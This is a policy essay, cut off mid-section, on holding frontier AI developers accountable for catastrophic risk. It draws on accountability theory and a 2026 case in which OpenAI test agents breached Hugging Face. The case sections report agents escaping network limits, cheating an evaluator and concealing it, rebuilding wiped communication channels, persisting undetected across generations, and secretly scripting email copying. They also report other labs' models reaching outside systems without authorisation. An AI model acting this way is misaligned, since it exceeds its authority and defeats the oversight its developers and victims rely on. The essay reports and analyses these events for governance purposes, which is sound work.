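# Holding AI Developers Accountable for Catastrophic Risk: What Is Legitimate and What Works

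## What accountability means, and a case to test it on

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train a model and by the company's revenue. Their models write software, search for security flaws and, as agents, carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The same abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, a biological weapon developed with a model's help, or a loss of human control over the models. Several US laws and bills set the threshold for catastrophic risk at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

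Calls to hold AI developers accountable intensified after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By "accountable", some people mean that the company should publish an explanation, others that it should pay damages, and a few that someone outside it should have the authority to stop its next training run. Anyone designing an accountability arrangement, or judging a demand for one, needs a narrower definition.

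### The parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the same elements apply to a company.

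The actor here is the developer, or someone inside it. The forum is the person or body to which the actor owes the account, which may be a court, a regulator, a board, a legislature or, more loosely, the public. The account consists of information about the actor's conduct and, when something has gone wrong, reasons for that conduct. Bovens excludes propaganda and statements addressed to nobody in particular. The actor must also feel obliged to come forward, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. This matters for AI because many safety commitments are voluntary. A promise can start an accountability relation, but it does little to hold the company accountable if the company can drop it as soon as the questions become awkward.

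Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition should include consequences, since one could hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Sanctions only have to be possible, so a forum that approves of what it hears need not punish anyone. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, an outside evaluator with no powers can contribute to accountability if a regulator or a court acts on the findings. Where nobody can act, the developer has only a duty to explain, which is answerability. *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on who controls frontier AI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), applies this test to company records that name the person behind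 each decision, and calls the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

Responsibility is broader than accountability. A person can be responsible for something because they have a duty towards it or caused it, even if they answer to no one. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates a looser sense of "accountable", a virtue that people praise in an organisation, from a stricter one, a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue, but outsiders can check only the mechanism.

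Transparency supplies a forum with facts but does not create the forum, so a developer can publish a long safety report that nobody has the job of reading or the power to act on. Liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm, is one of the consequences a court can impose after hearing both sides. Liability can also exist without accountability, as when a company settles a claim with a payment and explains nothing. Punishment is narrower still, because a forum may instead order a correction, block a decision or express approval. Even a deserved punishment does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability if it is imposed without a hearing.

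### Looking back and looking forward

After an accident, people ask who did what, whether their reasons were good, and who deserves blame. They also ask who must prevent the next one, which may be someone else. The engineer who left a gap in a test environment may have resigned, while the person best placed to close it is a manager who did nothing wrong. An inquiry that stops after finding a culprit can leave the gap open, but if it only makes recommendations, everyone may come to expect no consequences for carelessness.

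Accountability in the strict sense means judging conduct after it has happened. Grant and Keohane (2005) insist on this in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, where they class impeachment under the US Constitution as an accountability mechanism but the presidential veto as a check, because it stops an act before it takes effect. They add that people who expect a sanction may behave better beforehand. Bovens agrees, and gives a borderline case in which a parliamentary committee can require a minister to justify a negotiating position before leaving for Brussels, and force a change if the justification fails to convince. A developer that must persuade a regulator before releasing a model would be in much the same position.

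Bovens lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences, whereas Grant and Keohane place it outside accountability. This difference matters little for most purposes but a good deal for catastrophic risk, because a veto may be the only consequence that comes in time.

### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane sort accountability in world politics into seven mechanisms, by who judges and what they can do in response. The table applies their scheme to AI. Some of the examples have happened, such as the lawsuit described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and others are actions that someone could take.

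| Mechanism | Forum | Possible consequence | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Loss of pay, duties or job | OpenAI's executives could discipline managers who missed early signs of trouble |
| Supervisory | An outside body with authority over the organisation | Limits on what it may do | An independent team with power to halt a training run, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
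| Fiscal | Funders | Less money, or money with conditions | A legislature could attach safety conditions to defence spending on frontier models |
| Legal | Courts | Orders, damages, criminal penalties | California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in |
| Market | Investors and customers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Business customers could move to a rival after a safety failure |
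| Peer | Other organisations in the field | Loss of cooperation | Rivals could stop sharing security information with a developer that hid an incident |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of standing | Press coverage of the break-in could cost OpenAI public trust |

The first four rest mainly on delegation, in which someone has entrusted the actor with power or money, or has set the legal terms on which it operates. The last three rest on participation by people who deal with the actor or are affected by its actions.

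Companies fit this scheme unevenly. Grant and Keohane doubt that shareholders will object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders, because shareholders have the same interest in profit as the managers they oversee. Firms answer to the states that charter them, but beyond those borders they face only market and reputational pressure. That pressure can hurt a company with a brand to protect, as the campaign against sweatshops hurt Nike, but may barely affect one without. Keohane (2008), in *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, applied the seven mechanisms to multinational companies and concluded that firms need standing links with advocacy groups and other firms to hear demands in time. This advice is for firms that want to respond. If a frontier developer does not want to, people in countries that host no such developer have little power to make it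 respond, although a failure could harm them as easily as anyone else.

### Why catastrophic risk is a hard case

Holding a developer accountable after a catastrophe requires that someone is still able to judge it. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps permanent human disempowerment. Many people think that far-fetched, but the problem for accountability remains even if the probability is low, because no court would sit afterwards. A developer that cares only about sanctions has no more reason to fear a catastrophe that ends every court than to fear its own bankruptcy.

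Courts would still function after a lesser catastrophe, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose that a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and a purely self-interested board would base its spending on prevention on the smaller figure. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This limit matters little at the bottom of the legal range. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Such commitments are not cash, but a firm that can make them could probably survive a $1 billion judgment. Harms far above the threshold are the problem, and they are also hard to insure against. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports a discussion in Washington at which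 experts observed that AI risk is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and because different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. An insurer could therefore face many claims at once.

Learning from accidents may also be harder with AI. Aviation became safe partly through the study of many accidents, most of which the industry could survive. AI may not produce a series of smaller disasters before a very large one. It does produce near misses, events that do little damage but show how a catastrophe could happen, and these can substitute for accidents to some degree. But they are limited as evidence, because a more capable agent may be able to plan around a safeguard that held against its predecessor. A forum can therefore learn less from a good record with last year's models than from a good record with last year's aircraft.

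Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. For accountability, this means the developer would have to explain its decision to a forum that can refuse it before the developer acts. Courts and markets can still punish smaller failures along the way, and fear of punishment may improve a company's habits, but it would be optimistic to rely on those habits alone for the worst cases.

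### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July agents got around the limits on their network access, exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI intended to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. According to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and went looking for secret information to cheat the test with.

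According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) put the swarms at 1,200 agents in total and reported that they passed their work on to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks.

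OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point the company rebuilt the service that the agents had been using to communicate and wiped their messages. The agents set up a replacement within days of the evaluations restarting. For a forum, the delay of about two months is perhaps the most useful fact in the case, because the company took that long to identify the problem even with full access to its own systems and a visible sign that something was wrong.

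The known damage was modest. Hugging Face first reported, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or software. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, adds that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considered the events at OpenAI more serious, saying the company "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". By any of these accounts, the event falls well below the legal thresholds for catastrophe. It fits the definition of a near miss, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

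Other developers found similar failures once they looked. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company during a test that an outside firm was running. The failures continued after the summer. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

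### What the UN panel made of it, and who disagreed

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, in 2025. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities. The second, which troubles the panel more, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system once it had a goal at odds with theirs, enough ability to act on it, and an environment that did not stop it. In his view, a real system met all three conditions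 that summer.

The second reading affects what would count as a remedy. If a system fails through ignorance, a more competent system will fail less. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because better planning helps the system pursue the wrong goal, according to passages of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The brief also lists the ordinary defences that failed together, including network isolation and monitoring. It claims only that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, and it does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability. It adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a reason to doubt that it would be enough for each developer to answer to its own board.

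California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of rogue machines. He calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, and counts it as one of 80 known incidents. Recorded Future also treats the case as a failure of control, and notes in its post that the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu he suspects the companies are making a sales pitch, because frightening stories advertise how capable their products are. In July, before the brief appeared, Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint about the panel's preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

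These readings conflict less than they seem to. People at OpenAI chose both the training method and the network settings, so the company still has to answer for an agent with a misaligned goal, and it has more to explain. A forum that accepted only the cybersecurity reading might be satisfied with tighter isolation and faster alerts. A forum that took the panel's graver concern seriously would also ask how training produced the behaviour and what evidence there is that the next model will behave differently.

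OpenAI replied to Bonta that he had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This defence has some force against the charge of unusual carelessness, but is weaker as a claim that the problem came as a surprise. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises around a loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed that monitoring and response already lagged well behind what the models could do.

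## Testing whether a demand for accountability is just and useful

OpenAI's complaint that California's attorney general had singled it out was about fairness. Whether or not the complaint is right, it doesn't affect whether the lawsuit makes another break-in less likely. People often treat these two questions as one when they argue about AI companies, including in many of the demands that followed the summer of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage that recklessly designed agents cause, according to MeriTalk. The economist Dean Baker argues for criminal liability in Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026).

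Whether a penalty is just and whether it is useful are different questions, so it helps to keep a separate list of criteria for each. Threatening executives' families might well make the executives more careful, but it would be unjust. Fining a company that has already gone bankrupt may be just but prevent nothing.

### Six tests of justice

A demand for accountability is just to the extent that:

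1. The forum has authority to judge.
2. The accused could have known the rule beforehand.
3. The accused had control over what happened, or was at fault.
4. The penalty fits the wrong.
5. Like cases get like treatment.
6. The accused gets a hearing.

How strictly these tests apply depends on what the forum wants to do. Punishment should meet all six because it condemns the person who receives it. An order to halt a training run or compensate a victim need not blame anyone, so it can sometimes meet fewer.

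A forum needs authority to judge a developer, which can come from law, a contract or the developer's consent. Without this requirement, anyone with a grievance could appoint themselves judge. But people in countries whose courts have no jurisdiction over the developer may then have no forum. They still have a good claim to an explanation, and to some say in the risks that a foreign company imposes on them. That claim is a reason to set up a forum with authority over the developer, perhaps by treaty, but it does not entitle anyone to punish the developer without such a forum.

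Nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet, and a government that can invent offences after the event can use them against its enemies. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Writing rules in advance is difficult for frontier AI because a model may create a danger that no legislator foresaw, and an emergency may require action before a statute can be passed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, offers a possible solution. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would know in advance who can suspend a model and on what grounds, even though the bill does not describe every danger. An emergency can justify such a suspension, but not punishing a developer for breaking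 a rule that had not been written.

Hawley's proposal mixes two standards on fault. He would make companies liable when they design agents recklessly, but he also says that whoever breaks something should pay for it, which does not require fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Defenders of strict liability can say that a careful company's victims are just as injured, and that the company kept the profits from the activity that injured them. The company also had control in the sense that matters, because it could have chosen not to run the agents. This seems right as an argument for compensation, but it would not justify sending one of the company's executives to prison.

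It is easy to agree that penalties should be proportionate, but hard to measure whether they are. A forum could match the penalty to the damage or to the risk that the developer took, and after a near miss the two differ greatly. The known damage at Hugging Face was modest, so a penalty based on damage would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The risk that the developer knew about, or should have known about, is probably a better basis because the developer could act on it when making its decision.

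A prosecutor with limited staff can treat like cases alike without suing everyone at once, though the first defendant can always point to others. OpenAI's agents operated in large numbers and went undetected for weeks, which is a reason for California to start there, but that reason would become less convincing if the state never examined the similar failures at Anthropic and Meta. The grounds for choosing a target also have to match the purpose. In November, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded records from Apple, Meta, Google, Nvidia and other donors to President Trump's ballroom project, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. The donations are relevant to an inquiry into whether donors bought favours, but it would be indefensible to use the same list to choose which developers must answer for unsafe models.

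A hearing protects the accused from mistaken judgments. With frontier AI, it also helps whoever is judging the developer get the facts right, because the developer holds the logs and its engineers may be the only people who can interpret them. If AI agents are still spreading through someone's network, a regulator cannot wait for a hearing, because it cannot undo a catastrophe. It can order a halt first, hear the developer within days, and lift the halt if it was a mistake.

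### Retribution and prevention

People usually want a penalty for one of two reasons. The retributive view is that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. The preventive view is that the penalty will reduce future harm by frightening others, removing a dangerous person or forcing a change in practice. Baker takes the preventive view and denies any vindictive motive. He argues that companies need to know they face serious consequences if they let their models get out of control for profit.

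Retributivists and people who care only about prevention often support the same penalty, but they may disagree about a manager who knowingly switched off monitoring and has since retired. A retributivist would penalise her even if nobody ever heard of it. Someone who cared only about prevention might see no point in that, and would put the effort into her successor, who has done nothing wrong. They would also disagree about the size of the penalty. The retributivist would impose no more than the wrong warrants, while the other would impose whatever changes behaviour, which may be much more or much less.

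Neither prevention nor retribution is a safe basis for punishment on its own. If the public wrongly believed an executive guilty, punishing her might deter others just as well as punishing the real culprit, so someone who cared only about prevention would have no objection in principle. Punishing only for retribution could reach the right person and still leave the danger in place. A common compromise is to have penalties in order to prevent harm, but to punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. This suits catastrophic risk, where prevention has to be the main aim.

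Victims can have a claim to compensation that does not depend on deterrence or on anyone deserving punishment. Suppose an AI agent destroys a small firm's records and the company behind it then leaves the AI business. Making the company pay would deter nobody, and perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but the firm still has a good claim to compensation. A demand for accountability can therefore be worth making as redress even if it fails every test of usefulness, provided its supporters do not claim that it makes anyone safer.

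### Moral luck

Suppose two developers skip the same check, for the same reasons, before giving agents access to the internet. Nothing goes wrong at the first, but the second's agents shut down a hospital. Most people would blame the second developer more. Philosophers call this moral luck, because blame seems to depend on things that the person blamed did not control. Baker's comparison of AI executives with drunk drivers raises the same puzzle, because a drunk driver who gets home safely has been as reckless as one who kills a pedestrian.

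The tendency to judge decisions by their results is well established. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people online to rate decisions in medical scenarios, and found that participants rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly. The study was a preregistered replication of a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants. Separate groups saw the different outcomes, so participants could not compare them.

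Judging a decision by its result is a mistake if the decision-maker could not have foreseen that result. An accident can still be useful evidence when a forum does not know how careful a company was, since careless companies have more accidents. Once the forum knows that two companies were equally careless, an accident at one of them is no further evidence of how careful either was.

One fair response is to separate the penalty from the compensation. Both developers would pay the same penalty for skipping the check, and only the second would compensate the hospital. The case for this is even stronger when the aim is prevention. Suppose that skipping the check saves $50 million and leads to disaster one time in a thousand. If the forum reacts only to disasters, it has to threaten a $50 billion penalty to cancel the gain, and many companies could not pay that. A penalty a little above $50 million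 for every skipped check would have the same effect. But the forum would then have to find out about skipped checks that caused no disaster, and the developers responsible have a strong incentive not to disclose them.

### Five tests of usefulness

A demand for accountability is useful against catastrophe to the extent that:

1. It reaches someone who can change the risky decision.
2. It takes effect before the harm.
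3. The forum can obtain the facts it needs.
4. The expected penalty outweighs the gain from the risk.
5. It does not reward concealment.

A penalty can easily miss the person who had the power to act differently. Shareholders may bear the cost of a fine while the executive who set the release date keeps a bonus, and dismissing an engineer does little if the engineer could not have delayed the release. In a large company, though, it may be impossible to say who made a decision that came out of dozens of meetings. Penalising the whole company can then be the only way to reach the people who can change how it makes decisions.

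A threatened penalty and a veto can both pass the second test. But a forum that uses a veto has to rely on forecasts, so some of its alarms will be false and will delay products that people want. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the feared harm is irreversible than when it can be undone.

Establishing the facts is harder than most demands for accountability allow for. Hawley's bill would let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime and failed to build reasonable safeguards. To prove a case, prosecutors would need internal test results and messages showing what people knew and when. OpenAI needed about two months to understand its incident, and an outside forum that depends on what the company hands over would probably take longer.

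The fourth test can be written as p × S > G, where G is the gain from taking a risk, p is the chance that the forum detects and penalises it, and S is the size of the penalty. The penalty deters a purely self-interested developer only if this inequality holds. If releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million and the chance of a penalty is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion. If inspections raised that chance to 50 per cent, the penalty would only have to exceed $400 million. Better detection therefore lets a forum deter with a penalty that also looks proportionate. But some founders believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will decide humanity's future, and no fine is likely to outweigh that. An order to stop does not depend on how much they value being first.

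Harsh penalties can also make companies secretive. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for each near miss it reports, and one in ten hidden near misses comes to light. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for it exceeds $100 million. A forum can respond by penalizing prompt reports lightly and concealment heavily, but careless companies that report promptly will then receive lighter penalties than they deserve.

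Companies can manipulate measures as well as hide incidents. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers recount that the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, which hurt the company as a whole. A regulator that judged developers by how few incidents they reported should expect similar manipulation.

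### When having to answer improves judgment

Accountability might also work without any penalty, if people think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews the research to explain when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Reported benefits include better-calibrated estimates of probability and more attention to evidence against one's own view. But Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability made people more defensive, or more inclined to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent so much on it.

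Most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017). Accountability helps only when people respect the audience, do not know its views, and are free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Timing also matters, as Tetlock reports that people often criticise their own views in advance if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves.

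*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) experimentally tested a model of how people respond to being held accountable. According to the model, people who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, shift towards the audience's view because that takes the least effort. If they do not know the audience's view, they think more flexibly and self-critically. Once they have committed themselves to a position, they put their effort into defending it. Professionals seem to feel similar pressures. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated agency meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to their own constituency over the most accurate information. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) deals with a similar problem in government, where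 more accountability can make officials' decisions worse.

A hearing after an accident meets few of Tetlock's conditions, because the company has already taken a position and can usually guess what its questioners think. A review before release could meet more of them, if the developer knew from the start of training that it would have to justify the release to competent outsiders who had not stated a view.

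Such a review could focus on how the developer reached its decision (process accountability) or on how the model performed (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability, which led people to search for information more thoroughly and persist less with failing courses of action. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* summarises the experiment that comes closest to a developer's incentives, in which Pitesa and Thau had participants make simulated investments for someone else. Those who expected to explain the likely outcome made more of the risky choices likely to profit themselves at the other person's expense, while those who expected to explain their process made fewer.

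Other experiments are less encouraging. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability did better than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not on complex tasks, where they had to take the clues together. Judging whether a frontier model is dangerous is probably a complex task. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. This changed neither their accuracy nor their method, though it made them less confident. The evidence is also thin. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, a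 meta-analysis, covers nine experiments with 1,080 participants, all in laboratories and most with undergraduates.

Patil and colleagues add two doubts about the favourable results. The process groups usually did not know which procedures the evaluator approved of, so they had to think for themselves. Employees generally do know and can simply conform. The process groups also tended to get a respectful interview, while the outcome groups often got only a bonus scheme, so respect may explain part of the difference in results.

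Justice requires that a developer know the rules beforehand, but a developer that knows exactly what the forum wants to see can conform to that and stop thinking. A forum could reduce this conflict by publishing the standard while keeping its specific questions and test scenarios private. It should also check some results, such as whether outsiders can break a safeguard, because a company can follow every procedure and still have a model that escapes.

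### What popularity shows

AI was an issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but reports differ on what NBC's exit poll asked about. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes the question as one about data centres, while *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (Arab News) describes it as one about AI and data centres. In the poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Under either description, someone worried about electricity prices could give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. It adds that when voters chose from a list, the economy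 came first and the state of democracy second.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a coalition that large technology companies fund, warned against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He has an interest in saying so, but the exit polls do not contradict him. Polls on AI itself give a clearer picture:

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good, against 13 per cent who thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
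- A CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults the same month found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports.
- In May, 54 per cent of registered voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

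In a democracy, these answers can legitimately move a subject up the legislature's agenda. They also show which trade-offs people would accept, such as slower progress in return for more safety. The people who will bear both the delay and the danger should have a say in such choices. If enough voters agree, their representatives can pass a law that gives a forum the authority it lacked.

The popularity of a demand for accountability cannot show that a particular person was at fault or that a penalty would work. People's preferences between kinds of accountability do not seem to follow the evidence on results. In two studies of working managers, Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found that conservatives preferred outcome accountability and liberals preferred process accountability when the researchers named no policy area, but that these preferences reversed when the policy area was affirmative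 action.

### "Televised trials" on both lists

On election night, as results came in favouring the Democrats, a user of X suggested "televised trials" of technology executives. Senator Ed Markey replied that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents, so Markey was promising investigations, not trials. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath. The table compares the original demand with a version of Casar's that is limited to a specific safety incident.

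| Test | Televised trials of technology executives | Sworn hearings on a specific incident |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A court could hold one, but Congress cannot convict | Committees can compel testimony |
| Known rule | The demand names no offence | Not needed, since there is no verdict |
| Control or fault | Accuses a whole occupation | Can call the people who made the decisions |
| Fitting penalty | Public disgrace would come before any verdict | Embarrassment, which can still be severe |
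| Like treatment | Fails, if politics picks the defendants | Passes, if every developer with a similar incident gets a summons |
| Hearing | A real trial would provide one | Witnesses can answer, but politicians choose the questions |
| Reach | Good, if the defendants control releases | Good |
| Before harm | Only through fear | Possible before the next release |
| Facts | Court orders for evidence, but defendants can stay silent | Subpoenas, with a similar right to silence |
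| Outweighs the gain | Perhaps, if prison is a real prospect | Weak unless a law or an order follows |
| Concealment | Strong reason to hide near misses | Weaker reason to hide them |

The trials do best on reach and on the size of the threat, which is probably why they appeal to people who think fines are too small. A prosecutor could fix some of their faults by charging a named person under an existing law. Cameras would add little to such a trial except disgrace, and a defendant performing for viewers is unlikely to be self-critical. The damage to reporting is harder to fix. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and its executives would have had less reason to order that search if each discovery could put them on trial.

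Hearings are the better demand, though their value depends on the questions. Asking OpenAI why the unauthorised traffic in May led to no audit until July would be more useful than asking whether its executives are sorry. It is uncertain how much time Congress will spend on such questions. Democrats take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the expected subjects of oversight. But most of the late-November promises collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chipmaker Nvidia, its chief executive and its exports to China.

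## Deciding who has to answer: companies, executives or engineers

A committee that wants to know why unauthorised traffic in May did not lead to an audit until July has to decide whom to call. The engineers who noticed the traffic may have lacked the authority to order an audit, and the executives who had that authority may not have known about it. OpenAI as a company had both the information and the authority, but it cannot itself take an oath or be sent to prison.

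### Why blame disperses

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. One traditional answer is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about it. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which lets each member avoid blame. Thompson thought individuals should answer for their own contributions, and that ignorance should excuse them only if it was not their own fault.

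Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), listing it first among four barriers to accountability. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that no programmer seems to be at fault for one. The third is blaming the computer itself, and the fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for it. Developers can now use misalignment as an excuse in much the same way as bugs. OpenAI comes close to doing this in its reply to California, which says that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. Les Leopold is blunter in Common Dreams, calling "misalignment" a euphemism for being out of control.

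Learning systems seem to make responsibility even harder to assign. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behaviour, so Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

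In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an accident tends to fall on the human operator closest to it, however little control that person had. She compared the operator, who absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the company, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and had cut the crew from two people to one.

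### What the developer chose

The best reply to Matthias is that developers make many choices even when they cannot predict each action. OpenAI chose how to train its agents, how many to run at once and how far to restrict their access to the internet. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). That is a good reason not to blame an engineer for missing what one agent did, but it is a weak excuse for the company because it decided to run agents faster than its staff could watch them.

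A developer also does not have to foresee the exact harm. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but knows that tigers bite. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports the attorney Elimu Kajunju's argument that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim ignorance. How far this argument extends depends on how broadly one describes the danger. Every developer now knows that agents may break into computers, but a future model might do damage of a kind nobody has seen. Matthias's objection to blaming anyone would still have some force the first time that happened, though the victims would need compensation.

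California has written part of this reply into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously. As Leopold notes, the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. AB 316 therefore removes one defense but does not itself make anyone liable. A developer could still make much the same argument by saying that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to behave as it did. The law also does not apply in criminal trials.

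A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had said.

### Comparing the candidates

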